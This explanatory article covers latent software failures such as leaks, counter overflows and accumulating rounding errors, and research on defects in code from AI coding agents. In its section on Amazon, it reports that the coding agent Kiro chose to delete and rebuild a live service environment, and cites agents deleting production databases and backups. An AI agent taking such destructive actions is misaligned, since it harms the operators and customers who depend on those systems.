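In the example, the leak begins with the first request. A leak that begins only after something else goes wrong is harder to find. One such leak disrupted AWS for most of a working day in 2012.

Elastic Block Store (EBS) is the AWS service that provides virtual disks, called volumes. Each EBS storage server runs a small reporting agent that sends maintenance data to collection servers. In its summary of the event, AWS (2012) explains that this data isn't urgent and that the system tolerates gaps in it.

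In the week before the outage, the hardware of one collection server failed. Staff replaced it and updated its DNS record so that the agents would find the new machine. The update did not reach all of Amazon's internal DNS servers, and nobody noticed. Agents on some storage servers kept trying to contact the dead machine. No alarm went off because missing reports were normal, but a latent defect in the agent's handling of failed connections made it gradually use up memory as it retried.

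The agents leaked no memory as long as they could reach the collection servers, so a canary under those conditions would not have revealed this defect even if it had run for a year. The hardware failure and the incomplete DNS update together triggered the leak, and running time mattered only after that.

AWS monitored the total memory use of each server, but EBS servers normally use all their memory for customers' data, which makes it hard to say what level is too high. Memory use by individual programs would have been easier to interpret. In a hypothetical example, if an agent that normally needs 50 MB grew to 500 MB, its own memory use would make the problem obvious, but the increase would be only 0.7% of the total on a 64 GB server.

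AWS writes that the rate of memory loss had become "quite high" by Monday morning, but does not explain why. Dividing the spare memory by the earlier rate would have given too late a time for the failure.

At 10:00 a.m. Pacific time, a few volumes slowed down or stopped responding. As servers ran short of memory, EBS moved their work to healthy ones. But many servers ran out at about the same time, as one would expect if they had all lost contact with the same collection server the week before, and there weren't enough healthy ones left. By 11:00, a large number of volumes were stuck. Engineers then slowed the failover, and many volumes began to recover by themselves within half an hour. The engineers didn't find the cause until 3:10 p.m., partly because the surge of recovery work made it hard to see. Once they freed the memory the agent had taken, nearly all the volumes were working by 4:15.

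The failure affected only one of the region's five Availability Zones, which are separate groups of data centres, and customers with spare capacity in another zone could mostly carry on. But the recovery exposed further defects. Two different bugs stopped a few percent of the databases with a standby copy in another zone from switching to it. Another bug kept some load balancers sending traffic to the damaged zone. AWS also limited customers' management requests to protect the system, and later admitted that it had set the limit too low.

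AWS added an alarm for this leak and began monitoring each program's memory use. It also planned to cap the memory low-priority programs can use. The cap is the most useful measure because it works for leaks nobody has found yet. With a cap, the agent would have used up only its own allowance, and AWS would have lost some nonessential maintenance reports.

### PagerDuty, August 2025

A leak can also use up memory on machines that never received the new version. PagerDuty, a company that alerts engineers when their systems fail, had two outages on 28 August 2025. It was introducing a feature that recorded how customers used their API keys and sent the records through Kafka, a widely used system for passing messages between programs. A program normally reuses one connection, called a producer, to send its messages. PagerDuty writes that a logical error caused the new feature to create a new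 producer for every API request.

Kafka keeps some information in memory about each producer. During PagerDuty's August 28 outages, it was tracking nearly 4.2 million extra producers an hour at the peak, 84 times the usual number of new ones, according to BTW Media. Memory use on the Kafka servers rose slowly and steadily until they ran out, and the failure then spread through the cluster. PagerDuty's *August 28 Kafka Outages* puts the start at 03:53 UTC. Some notifications arrived late for customers, who rely on PagerDuty to report outages.

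PagerDuty rolled the feature out in stages, to 1% of traffic on 21 August, 5% and then 25% on 27 August, and 75% on 28 August. The Kafka servers lost memory at a rate roughly proportional to these percentages. If, for example, the feature would fill the spare memory in 5 hours at 75%, it would take 375 hours, or more than 15 days, at 1%, but the 1% stage lasted only six days. The early stages were therefore the least able to expose the defect, and the later ones were too short to do so.

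A control group would not have helped much either. Requests with and without the new feature depended on the same Kafka servers, so both groups would have slowed down together. The team responsible for the feature did not at first connect it to the outage. The second, smaller outage helped PagerDuty find the cause.

### Counters that run out

Unlike a leak, a counter overflow gives no warning, because the program works normally until the count passes its limit. The time this takes depends only on the counter's size and the unit it counts.

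| Counter | Largest value | Time until it overflows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Milliseconds, 32 bits | 4,294,967,295 | 49.7 days |
| Hundredths of a second, 31 bits and a sign | 2,147,483,647 | 248.6 days |
| Hours, 15 bits and a sign | 32,767 | 3 years and 270 days |

The middle row almost certainly describes a counter in the Boeing 787. The airliner's generator control units manage its electrical generators, and each unit has an internal software counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power. The unit then goes into a failsafe mode and its generator stops supplying power. A directive from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), published in the Federal Register (2015), gives the 248 days but not the counter's size or unit. A signed 32-bit count of hundredths of a second fits the figure very closely.

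The 787 has four main generators on its engines, so it can lose one and keep flying. But if the crew or mechanics had switched on all four of their control units at the same time, the units would fail together, in any phase of flight. The FAA warned that this could lead to loss of control. Boeing had found the defect in laboratory testing, and the FAA considered it serious enough to put the directive into force without first asking for public comment.

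The directive required airlines to switch off each plane's electrical power at least every 120 days, which took one hour of work at an estimated cost of $85. This interval allowed for one missed power-off, since the plane would still have reached only 240 days by the next.

Apple's macOS has a counter like the one in the first row. It measures the milliseconds since the Mac started, and macOS uses it to decide when to clear away closed connections, normally after 30 seconds. In 2026, Photon, an AI company that keeps Macs running continuously, found that after about 49.7 days the Macs could not open new network connections. Photon's *We Found a Ticking Time Bomb in macOS TCP Networking* reports the same result on two machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *macOS has a 49.7-day networking time bomb built in*, the counter gets stuck near its limit. TechSpot's *Weird macOS bug blocking new network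 connections* attributes this to a safeguard meant to keep the count from going backwards. The safeguard treats the counter's return to zero as a backward step and blocks it.

With the clock stopped, the 30 seconds never pass, so closed connections pile up. Each one holds a port, a numbered slot that a new connection needs. The overflow has in effect started a leak, and the time to failure is again the number of free ports divided by the rate at which they are used up. A Mac with 16,000 free ports that opens one connection a second runs out in about four and a half hours. It seems fine until then, and even afterwards it still answers a ping, the simplest test of whether a machine is reachable.

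Two companies that rent out Macs say the defect first appeared in macOS 26.0, but they disagree on whether Apple has fixed it. GreenMini's *macOS Tahoe networking bug after 49 days uptime* says version 26.4 contains a fix, while vBoxx's *macOS Tahoe TCP networking bug after 49 days of uptime* lists 26.4.1 as still affected. Testing a claimed fix by waiting to see whether the failure recurs takes another seven weeks.

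### Drives that fail together

In November 2019 a supplier told the server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) about a defect in the firmware (built-in software) of certain solid-state drives. HPE warned customers that the drives would fail after 32,768 hours of operation, or 3 years, 270 days and 8 hours. That number (2¹⁵) is one more than a signed 16-bit counter can hold (last row of the table), and The Register (2019) guessed that a counter had overflowed. HPE did not confirm this, but a coincidence seems unlikely.

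Restarting the drive can't postpone this failure, because the drive counts its total hours of use and that count has to persist when the power is off. According to HPE's bulletin, reproduced in StorageNewsletter's *HPE Firmware to Fix SSD Failure* (2019), neither the drive nor its data could be recovered after the failure, and drives put into service at the same time would probably fail almost simultaneously.

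Companies protect data by keeping it on several drives, often in an arrangement called RAID, which can survive the loss of one or two of them. This works because drives normally fail at different times. Suppose two drives hold copies of the same data, each has a 1% chance of failing in a year, and replacing a failed drive and copying the data back takes a day. The chance of losing one of the drives in a year is about 2%, and the chance that the other fails during the day of recovery is 0.01/365, or about 1 in 36,500. The chance of losing both copies in a year is therefore less than 1 in 1.8 million.

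If the company installed both drives on the same afternoon, and both have the HPE defect, they will fail within hours of each other. The company will then almost certainly lose both copies, and a third copy on a drive from the same delivery would not prevent the loss. If the company had installed the second drive a week after the first, it would have a week to make a new copy. Using drives from different manufacturers would also help, as long as their firmware differs.

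A second defect, which HPE learned of in February 2020, made some drives fail after 40,000 hours, or a little over four and a half years. Since 40,000 is not a power of two, a simple overflow is a poor explanation. In an advisory quoted by The Stack, Dell attributed the failure to a faulty check on a circular buffer, a list that starts again from the beginning once it is full. The check set the highest permitted position one too low, so the drive presumably stopped when it reached the last position, which was valid.

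This defect may have taken down Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, in July 2022. The disk in its main server failed, the operators switched to a fallback server, and that server's disk had failed by the next morning. OnlineOrNot's *[Automated] Website was inaccessible* (2022) records an outage of 7 hours and 42 minutes, during which the operators restored the site from backups. Hacker News blamed only disk failure. People discussing the outage online later linked it to the 40,000-hour defect, and if they were right, a fix had been available for two years.

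### How frequent releases hide these defects

The leak in the first example takes 56 hours to stop a machine. If the team releases a new version every day, each machine restarts after 24 hours with more than half its spare memory left, so the leak could stay in the program for years without causing a failure. Even monthly releases would restart machines often enough to keep a seven-week counter from overflowing.

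The restarts protect the service only while they continue. If the last release of the week goes out at 5 p.m. on Friday and traffic stays steady, the memory runs out at about half past midnight on Monday. With less weekend traffic, it would last a few hours longer and might run out as people arrive at work. A long weekend or a two-week Christmas release freeze would also exhaust the memory on every machine that restarted at about the same time. The engineers would be confused because nobody had changed anything for days.

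Ordinary users get the same accidental protection from restarts. Particle.news' *macOS Bug Knocks Out Networking After 49.7 Days of Uptime* reports that people who restart their Macs to install updates may never see the networking fault. Servers that run for weeks, including those used for AI work, are the machines at risk.

Restarts can also lead engineers to blame the wrong release. Suppose a leak has been in the program for a year, and machines start to fail three days after a new release. Engineers roll back to the previous version, and the failures stop because the rollback restarted every machine and freed its memory. The old version has the same leak, so the failures will return after another three days. Engineers can check for this by restarting some machines without changing their version and seeing whether they recover just as well.

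### Planned restarts

Some teams restart their programs on purpose. In *Software rejuvenation* (1995), Huang, Kintala and colleagues at AT&T Bell Labs proposed stopping a program at a quiet time and restarting it from a clean state before it could fail. They tried the method on a system that collected billing data for telephone companies' operations. Such restarts are useful because programs can gradually decline as they run, which researchers call software aging. It includes leaks, files that a program locks and never releases, and numeric errors that build up.

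The paper derives conditions under which a planned restart is worth its cost. A simplified version is easy to work out. Let a planned restart interrupt the service for r minutes and a crash for f minutes. If the program would crash after L hours, restarting it every T hours (with T shorter than L) reduces the total interruption when

r/f < T/L

If a service restarts daily and would otherwise crash after 56 hours, T/L is 24/56, or 0.43. Planned restarts then reduce total disruption if each is less than 43% as disruptive as a crash, which is usually easy to achieve. If a restart takes one minute and a crash causes 30 minutes of downtime, the service is down for 7 minutes a week instead of about 90.

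The calculation assumes that the crash depends on running time. If one request in a million crashes the program, a crash is just as likely a minute after a restart as a month after, and planned restarts only add interruptions. Restarts can therefore reduce only the failures due to aging. Bernstein and Kintala (2004), in *Software Rejuvenation*, claim that the method makes software a hundred times more reliable. Even if restarts prevented every failure due to aging, aging would have to cause 99% of all failures for this claim to hold. If it causes half, restarts can at best halve the number. Some systems may come close to 99%, but Bernstein and Kintala helped invent the method, and their figure shouldn't be taken as typical.

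Spinellis (2007) objects that regular restarts hide latent bugs. He argues that complaints and jokes about Windows crashes pushed Microsoft to find the bugs behind them, and that if early versions of Windows had restarted every night, many of those bugs would have survived for years and surfaced later in larger systems, where they would be harder to analyse.

He is right about restarts that a team adopts without knowing why they help. Nobody then knows how long the program can run before it crashes, and that time can become shorter than the interval between restarts. If a new customer's requests lose 2,000 bytes each instead of 200, the memory in the example lasts under six hours and a nightly restart no longer prevents the crash. The Amazon leak sped up in a similar way. But his objection is weaker if engineers record memory use before each restart, because they can then see the leak and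 how fast it is growing.

The FAA's treatment of the 787 is a good example of the sound use of restarts. Boeing knew the cause and the exact time to failure, and the 120-day limit left a wide safety margin. The FAA called the power-offs an interim measure from the start, and its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) gave airlines 12 months to install corrected software, after which they could stop the power-offs.

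Restart timing also affects how many machines fail at once. Completely switching off a 787 resets all its control units together, so their counters show the same running time. This was acceptable because no unit would run for anywhere near 248 days. In a data centre, engineers can restart machines on different days, so that if they have misjudged the time to failure, the machines will fail a few at a time and the others can take over their work.

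## The Patriot battery and the Vancouver index: rounding errors that accumulate

A rounding error can also grow as a program runs, gradually making its answers wrong without ever crashing it. Such an error contributed to the deaths of 28 American soldiers on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, when an Iraqi Scud missile hit their barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Saǧlam's *Deadly Round-Off Error* puts the number of injured at 98.

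The Patriot missile battery protecting the nearby air base failed to track the Scud. The Army fired no Patriots at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, examined the battery's software, and its report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) attributes the failure to the way the computer converted time.

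### A clock that lost a third of a second

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict where a missile would be, the computer had to convert this count into seconds, which meant multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has endlessly many digits, as 1/3 has in decimal. The computer's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, were only 24 bits long, and that left room for 23 binary digits after the point:

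0.1 = 0.000110011001100110011001100…

stored value = 0.00011001100110011001100

The stored value was too small by about 0.000000095, so the converted time lost that many seconds at every tick. In 100 hours the clock ticked 3,600,000 times, and the loss added up to about 0.34 seconds.

This mattered because the radar system's range gate depends on the time. When the radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the range gate calculates a small area where the object should appear next. The system confirms an object found there as a Scud and ignores everything outside. A wrong time shifts this area away from the missile. GAO reports the size of the shift after different running times. It also gives the percentages for 8 and 20 hours, and the others follow from them because the shift grows in proportion to time.

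| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

At a shift of 50% or more, the system can no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, about five times as long as it could run before tracking failed.

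After one hour the shift was only 7 metres, so a tester tracking a target then would have seen a healthy system. The Army modified the software six times during the conflict, and each installation required shutting a battery down for at least an hour or two. Every new version therefore started with its clock at zero, like a freshly restarted canary.

The Patriot's designers expected it to stay in one place for only a few hours and to shoot at aircraft flying at up to 1,500 miles an hour. The clock error that builds up over four hours shifts the predicted position of such an aircraft by about 9 metres. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries stayed in place for long periods and were used against Scuds, which fly at about 3,750 miles an hour.

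### How a partial correction made the error dangerous

GAO's explanation is puzzling because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the clock's absolute reading, as Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* in July 1992. If both readings are 0.34 seconds slow, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all the error. For pulses a second apart, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, in which time a Scud travels less than two millimetres.

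Skeel made further inquiries and found that programmers had added a more accurate conversion routine to help the Patriot cope with fast missiles. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer then subtracted a time converted the old way from a time converted the new way. The Patriot's software was in assembly language, but a short Python program shows the effect:

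```python
TENTH = 838860 / 2**23                     # 0.1 cut to 23 binary digits

def old_seconds(ticks): return ticks * TENTH
def new_seconds(ticks): return ticks / 10

first, second = 3_600_000, 3_600_010       # one second apart, after 100 hours

old_seconds(second) - old_seconds(first)   # 0.999999
new_seconds(second) - new_seconds(first)   # 1.0
new_seconds(second) - old_seconds(first)   # 1.3433
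```

The old code made a small error in every time it computed, which did no harm. The correction made only some of the times more accurate, so the elapsed time between a corrected time and an uncorrected one was wrong. A reviewer could easily have approved the correction, because each change was an improvement and the fault was in lines the programmers hadn't touched.

### The warning from Israel

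American commanders did not attach data recorders to their Patriots, because they thought a recorder might cause an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders used recorders, and on 11 February the Army's Patriot Project Office received their data, which showed the 20% shift after eight hours.

Army officials assumed that other users did not run their systems for so long, but they corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February. They did not use the Israeli data to work out how long a Patriot could run before it stopped working, although the calculation is simple: if the range gate shifts by 20% in 8 hours, it shifts by 50% in 20. On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but it did not say how long that was. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours on the 25th, so it must have last restarted by the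 21st.

Restarting a Patriot took 60 to 90 seconds and reset its clock to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have kept the shift below the level at which tracking fails and taken less than five minutes a day, but nobody had told the crews that they needed to. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because the Army had to arrange air and ground transport in wartime.

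Correct software might not have saved the soldiers. The rounding error explains why the battery did not engage the missile, but Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### The Vancouver index

The Vancouver Stock Exchange introduced an index in January 1982 at a value of 1,000. Each time a stock price changed, a computer updated the index and dropped every digit after the third decimal place. National Law Review's *Why round when truncating so much easier* quotes an example from the Wall Street Journal, in which 540.32567 became 540.325 although 540.326 was closer.

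Each truncation lowered the Vancouver index by less than a thousandth of a point, but the computer calculated each new value from the previous one, so the losses accumulated. If it had recalculated the index from the stock prices every time, the error would never have exceeded 0.001.

Floyd (1985), in *Many a nickle makes a muckle*, checked the published size of the loss. The Toronto Star had reported that the exchange calculated the index to four decimals and cut it to three. The lost digit could be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so the average update lost 0.00045 points. The Wall Street Journal gives 2,800 updates on an average day, which makes the daily loss

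2,800 × 0.00045 = 1.26 points

Over 22 months, at 21 trading days a month, that comes to about 582 points. When consultants corrected the index in November 1983, it rose 574.081 points, from 524.811 to 1,098.892. The close match is partly luck, because the number of updates is approximate and the estimate ignores how later price changes affected the points already lost.

The error grew faster over time. According to the Star, the index stood at 725 a year after the start, when it should have been 960. That was a loss of 235 points in the first year, and the index lost another 339 in the next ten months. Each update added to the error, so busier trading would have made it grow faster.

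If the computer had kept many digits and rounded to the nearest thousandth, it would have rounded up about as often as down, and after 1.3 million updates the index would typically have been off by about a third of a point. Rounding from only four decimals can bias the index upward, because a final 5 is exactly halfway and programmers usually round it up. That would add 0.00005 points to the average update, or about 65 points over 22 months.

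The fault would have been hard to notice from the index alone. If the index's ordinary daily movements had a standard deviation of 10 points, a drift of 1.26 points a day would take about 567 trading days to stand out by three standard deviations, by the same arithmetic as for a canary's error rate. That is longer than the fault lasted. The fault was much clearer when the index was compared with the prices of the stocks themselves. According to Szpiro (2006), in *The Secret Life of Numbers*, their average value had risen by some 10% while the index had fallen by nearly half.

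### Claude's answers in August and September 2025

An index should agree with the prices it is based on, but a language model's output is harder to check because many different answers to a question can be acceptable. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made some of its Claude models' answers worse for several weeks.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Anthropic's response |
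| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers from the model Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed from 4 September |
| A misconfiguration corrupted output | 25 August | For example, Thai characters in an English answer, or obvious syntax errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
| New code chose words wrongly | 25 or 26 August | The most likely next word sometimes dropped out | Rollbacks from 4 September |

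The third fault began with numeric precision. Claude produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible token and chooses at random among the likely ones. Anthropic's models calculated these probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for a chip, could convert some steps to 32 bits to make them faster. In this 16-bit format, 0.4012 and 0.4004 round to the same number. A 16-bit step would treat two tokens with those probabilities as equally likely, while a 32-bit step would rank one higher. When the steps ranked the tokens differently, the most likely token was sometimes left out of the choice.

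Anthropic had noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers fixed the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, thinking they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been masking a separate compiler bug. A fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results, though only with certain models and batch sizes. As with the Patriot, correcting the arithmetic exposed a fault that had been doing no visible harm. However, the error did not accumulate from one answer to the next, and the same question could get a good answer one time and a bad one the next.

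Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks (standard sets of questions) and safety evaluations, and releases them to small canary groups first. The evaluations did not show the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations.

Evaluation noise is easy to underestimate. The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. Suppose the model normally answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly, but only 40% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of the questions go to those servers, its score falls from 80% to 79.68%. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the standard deviation from chance alone is about 1.3 percentage points. It would take about 140,000 questions for the drop to reach three standard deviations.

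On 29 August a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing made the first fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. With the same invented scores, about 350 questions would then have been enough, but only if they had been routed like customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch such faults.

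Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback until they became more frequent and persistent in late August, when it opened an investigation. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's change. Privacy rules also limited their access to the conversations in which Claude had performed badly.

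In a status notice quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that the first fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That was true for most of August, but about 30% of those who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Someone who sends 45 requests, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, has about a 30% chance of being affected. The actual misrouting was less evenly spread across users, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

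A similar episode occurred the next spring despite better evaluations. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) describes three changes to Claude Code that affected different users at different times. One made the model reason less by default. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, but users soon found Claude Code less intelligent. Another change was supposed to clear Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. In Anthropic's account, quoted by Willison (2026), a bug cleared it again at every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. A test session without an hour's break would not have triggered this bug.

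Users' complaints are noisy evidence too, because an engineer can't tell from them alone whether there is one serious defect, several small ones or none. OpenAI investigated similar reports about its coding agent, Codex, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several smaller problems and some changes in behaviour over time, but no large fault that would explain a consistent decline.

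### Why drift rarely raises an alarm

CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed millions of computers, so the failure was obvious. Rounding errors can go unnoticed because an index value of 540.325 looks as reasonable as 540.326. At Dhahran, the Patriot found nothing in its range gate, just as it would have if there were no missile. When software reports no errors, engineers need to compare its output with a correct answer from another source. A control group running the old version can provide one only if that version was right. The Vancouver index had dropped digits from the start, so it had no correct older version to compare with.

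Some wrong answers also have no consequences until a result falls close to a limit. In German parliamentary elections, a party needs 5% of the vote to win seats. In a 1992 regional election in Schleswig-Holstein, the Greens seemed to have exactly 5.0% because the software had rounded up their true share of 4.97%. Officials announced the result before anyone found the error. According to the National Law Review, the software had been in use for years without anyone noticing the rounding, presumably because no party's result had fallen in the narrow range where it mattered.

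*Embarrassments due to rounding error* (Stewart, 1999) describes four cases, including the German one. Stewart had asked fellow mathematicians for examples and received 64 messages within two days, but he was surprised that they described so few incidents. He joked that the problems caused by roundoff seem to be "at the level of roundoff". Serious cases may indeed be rare, but people can report only the errors they have discovered, and the error that halved the Vancouver index went uncorrected for 22 months.

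By the time someone discovers drift, it may have damaged stored data. Restarting a Patriot removed its error because the clock went back to zero. But restarting the Vancouver computer, or installing a corrected program, would not have recovered the lost points, because the next update would have started from the wrong stored value. Similarly, Anthropic's rollbacks could not correct any faulty code from Claude that customers had already added to their own programs.

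Official statistics have a similar problem. Gittings (1991), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found that rounding had distorted the monthly changes of the 1960s in an American consumer price index. Statisticians had rebased the series, rescaling old values so that a more recent period equals 100. Suppose an index was 90.0, 90.2 and 90.3 in three successive months. Dividing these values by three and rounding to one decimal gives 30.0, 30.1 and 30.1. The first rise was 0.2% but now appears as 0.3%, and the second has disappeared. Economists can recover the true changes only from the original figures.

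## What is known about defects in code written by coding agents

Most of the failures described so far predate coding agents, and Microsoft says that AI had no part in the largest recent one. The best-known dispute over AI-assisted programming and outages concerns Amazon. In early March 2026, an outage of nearly six hours on its shopping site and app left customers unable to pay, see prices or open their accounts. Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that this was one of four serious incidents on the retail site in a single week.

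### The dispute at Amazon

Amazon's engineers met on 10 March to discuss the outages. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning they did widespread damage. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among several factors and said that good practices and safeguards for new uses of generative AI were not yet fully in place. It also said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change.

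Someone deleted the reference to AI from the note before the meeting. Roytburg writes that the Financial Times saw both versions, while Fortune (2026) credits CNBC with reporting the deletion. The person who deleted the reference may have done so because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing, and the deletion alone doesn't show which.

In a public reply, Amazon says that none of the outages reviewed at the meeting involved AI-written code. It says only one involved an AI tool, and that in this case an engineer followed wrong advice the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon adds that its systems let this mistake do more damage than it should have. It also says it introduced no new approval rule for engineers who use AI tools.

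According to Roytburg, the note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Amazon's reply covers only a few outages within about a week, so it leaves open whether AI-written code contributed to the earlier incidents. The note and the reply also differ in whether they refer to AI-assisted or AI-written changes. A change that an engineer writes on an AI tool's advice is AI-assisted but not AI-written.

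NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon also announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems. Engineers must document their changes and get two reviews before deployment. This is consistent with Amazon's denial if the rule applies to all changes, regardless of how engineers wrote them.

The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* reports that Amazon stands by an earlier statement that it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. Amazon knows more about its outages than any reporter does, but it also makes AI coding tools and has an interest in defending them. It gave The Register no data that outsiders could use to check the claim.

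In an earlier incident, in mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, cites four people familiar with the matter who say Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the service's environment. The interruption lasted 13 hours and affected parts of mainland China.

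Amazon attributes Kiro's deletion of the environment to user error, namely misconfigured access controls, and says the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The permissions explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

Employees also described a second outage involving Amazon's Q Developer tool. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false". But it had told the Financial Times that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which suggests that some incident did occur.

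None of the events reported at Amazon is known to be a latent defect in code that an agent wrote. Kiro's deletion did its damage at once, so it was not latent. It also calls for a different remedy, since tighter permissions can stop an agent from deleting a live service but can't prevent a leap-day mistake in code that a colleague has approved. The six-hour retail outage involved faulty software, but Amazon linked it to a deployment rather than an old fault, and it says AI did not write the code. The wiki page is the closest parallel because its outdated advice was harmless until somebody followed it, but the fault was in a document.

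*AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes one agent that deleted a company's production database in July 2025 and another that deleted a start-up's database and its backups in nine seconds in April 2026. Woodruff believes programmers are merging AI-written code faster than they can review it, but he concedes that critics can't point to a single outage that such code caused.

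### Fixes to agents' code after merging

Researchers have more data on open-source projects, because the history of the code is public. A programmer or an agent proposes a change as a pull request, and if the project merges it, anyone can see how often later changes fix it.

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) studied 6,774 merged pull requests by five agents, dating from December 2024 to July 2025. They looked for later fixes, merged within 30 days, that changed at least one of the same files. Of the agents' pull requests that they could follow for the full 30 days, 22.9% had such a fix. Because a later fix to the same file may repair something else, two of the researchers judged a sample of the fixes by hand. A language model that agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other judged the rest. Only 4.5% of the agents' pull requests had a fix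 for a fault they had introduced, so counting every fix to the same file would overstate the share about fivefold.

To compare agents fairly with people, the researchers used the same period for both, ending in June 2025. In that period, 3.68% of the agents' requests needed a confirmed fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39), so the true difference could be slight or more than twofold.

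Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Later changes altered or removed agents' lines at roughly the same rate as people's lines (ratio 1.11, interval 0.85 to 1.45). But corrections such as bug fixes altered agents' lines at 1.49 times the rate for people's lines (interval 1.05 to 2.12). Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's lines.

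Xia and Miller also ran an automatic security checker over the code. It raised 1.51 times as many high-severity warnings per line for agents' code as for people's. Agents' code needed relatively more maintenance in projects that merged more requests without review. Each extra ten percentage points of unreviewed requests was associated with about 6% more maintenance, in the same relative terms. This is only a correlation, and teams that skip reviews may be careless in other ways.

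A third study, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026), compared 2,275 merged requests by agents with 2,275 by people, all from popular Python projects. In contrast to the earlier studies, it found that the agents' requests were about as likely as the human ones to introduce a bug, or less likely, though most of the differences were not statistically significant.

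The results depend partly on how researchers measure. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) studied how long 854,139 lines from 215 projects lasted before being changed for any reason. They analysed the data in 88 defensible ways. In most of the analyses that found a clear difference, code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code.

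Rahman and colleagues found no clear evidence that code written by Devin, an agent that works with little supervision, is modified sooner than human code. When they treated every line as independent, Devin's code was modified sooner in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. But a single commit (a saved set of changes) can rewrite thousands of lines, so counting each line as separate evidence greatly overstates the certainty of the result. Once they allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 comparisons still showed a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

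Rahman and colleagues also applied Xia and Miller's method to their own data and likewise found no clear overall difference between agents and people. However, whether they found the higher rate of corrections depended on how they classified the purpose of each change. Simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human judges, while language models agreed with them about as well as two people agree with each other. Xia and Miller had used rules, with a language model for doubtful cases, and their classifications closely matched the labels one of them had given 100 changes by hand. Their finding is still the best available estimate over six months, but it needs confirmation on other projects.

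These studies mostly cover code from 2025, when agents ran on weaker models than they do now. Their human samples probably include some code that programmers wrote with AI help and did not label, which would make the difference between agents and people look smaller than it is.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses private records from a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, so it includes code from more recent models. By the end, the number of pull requests per developer had risen to 2.09 times its earlier level, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

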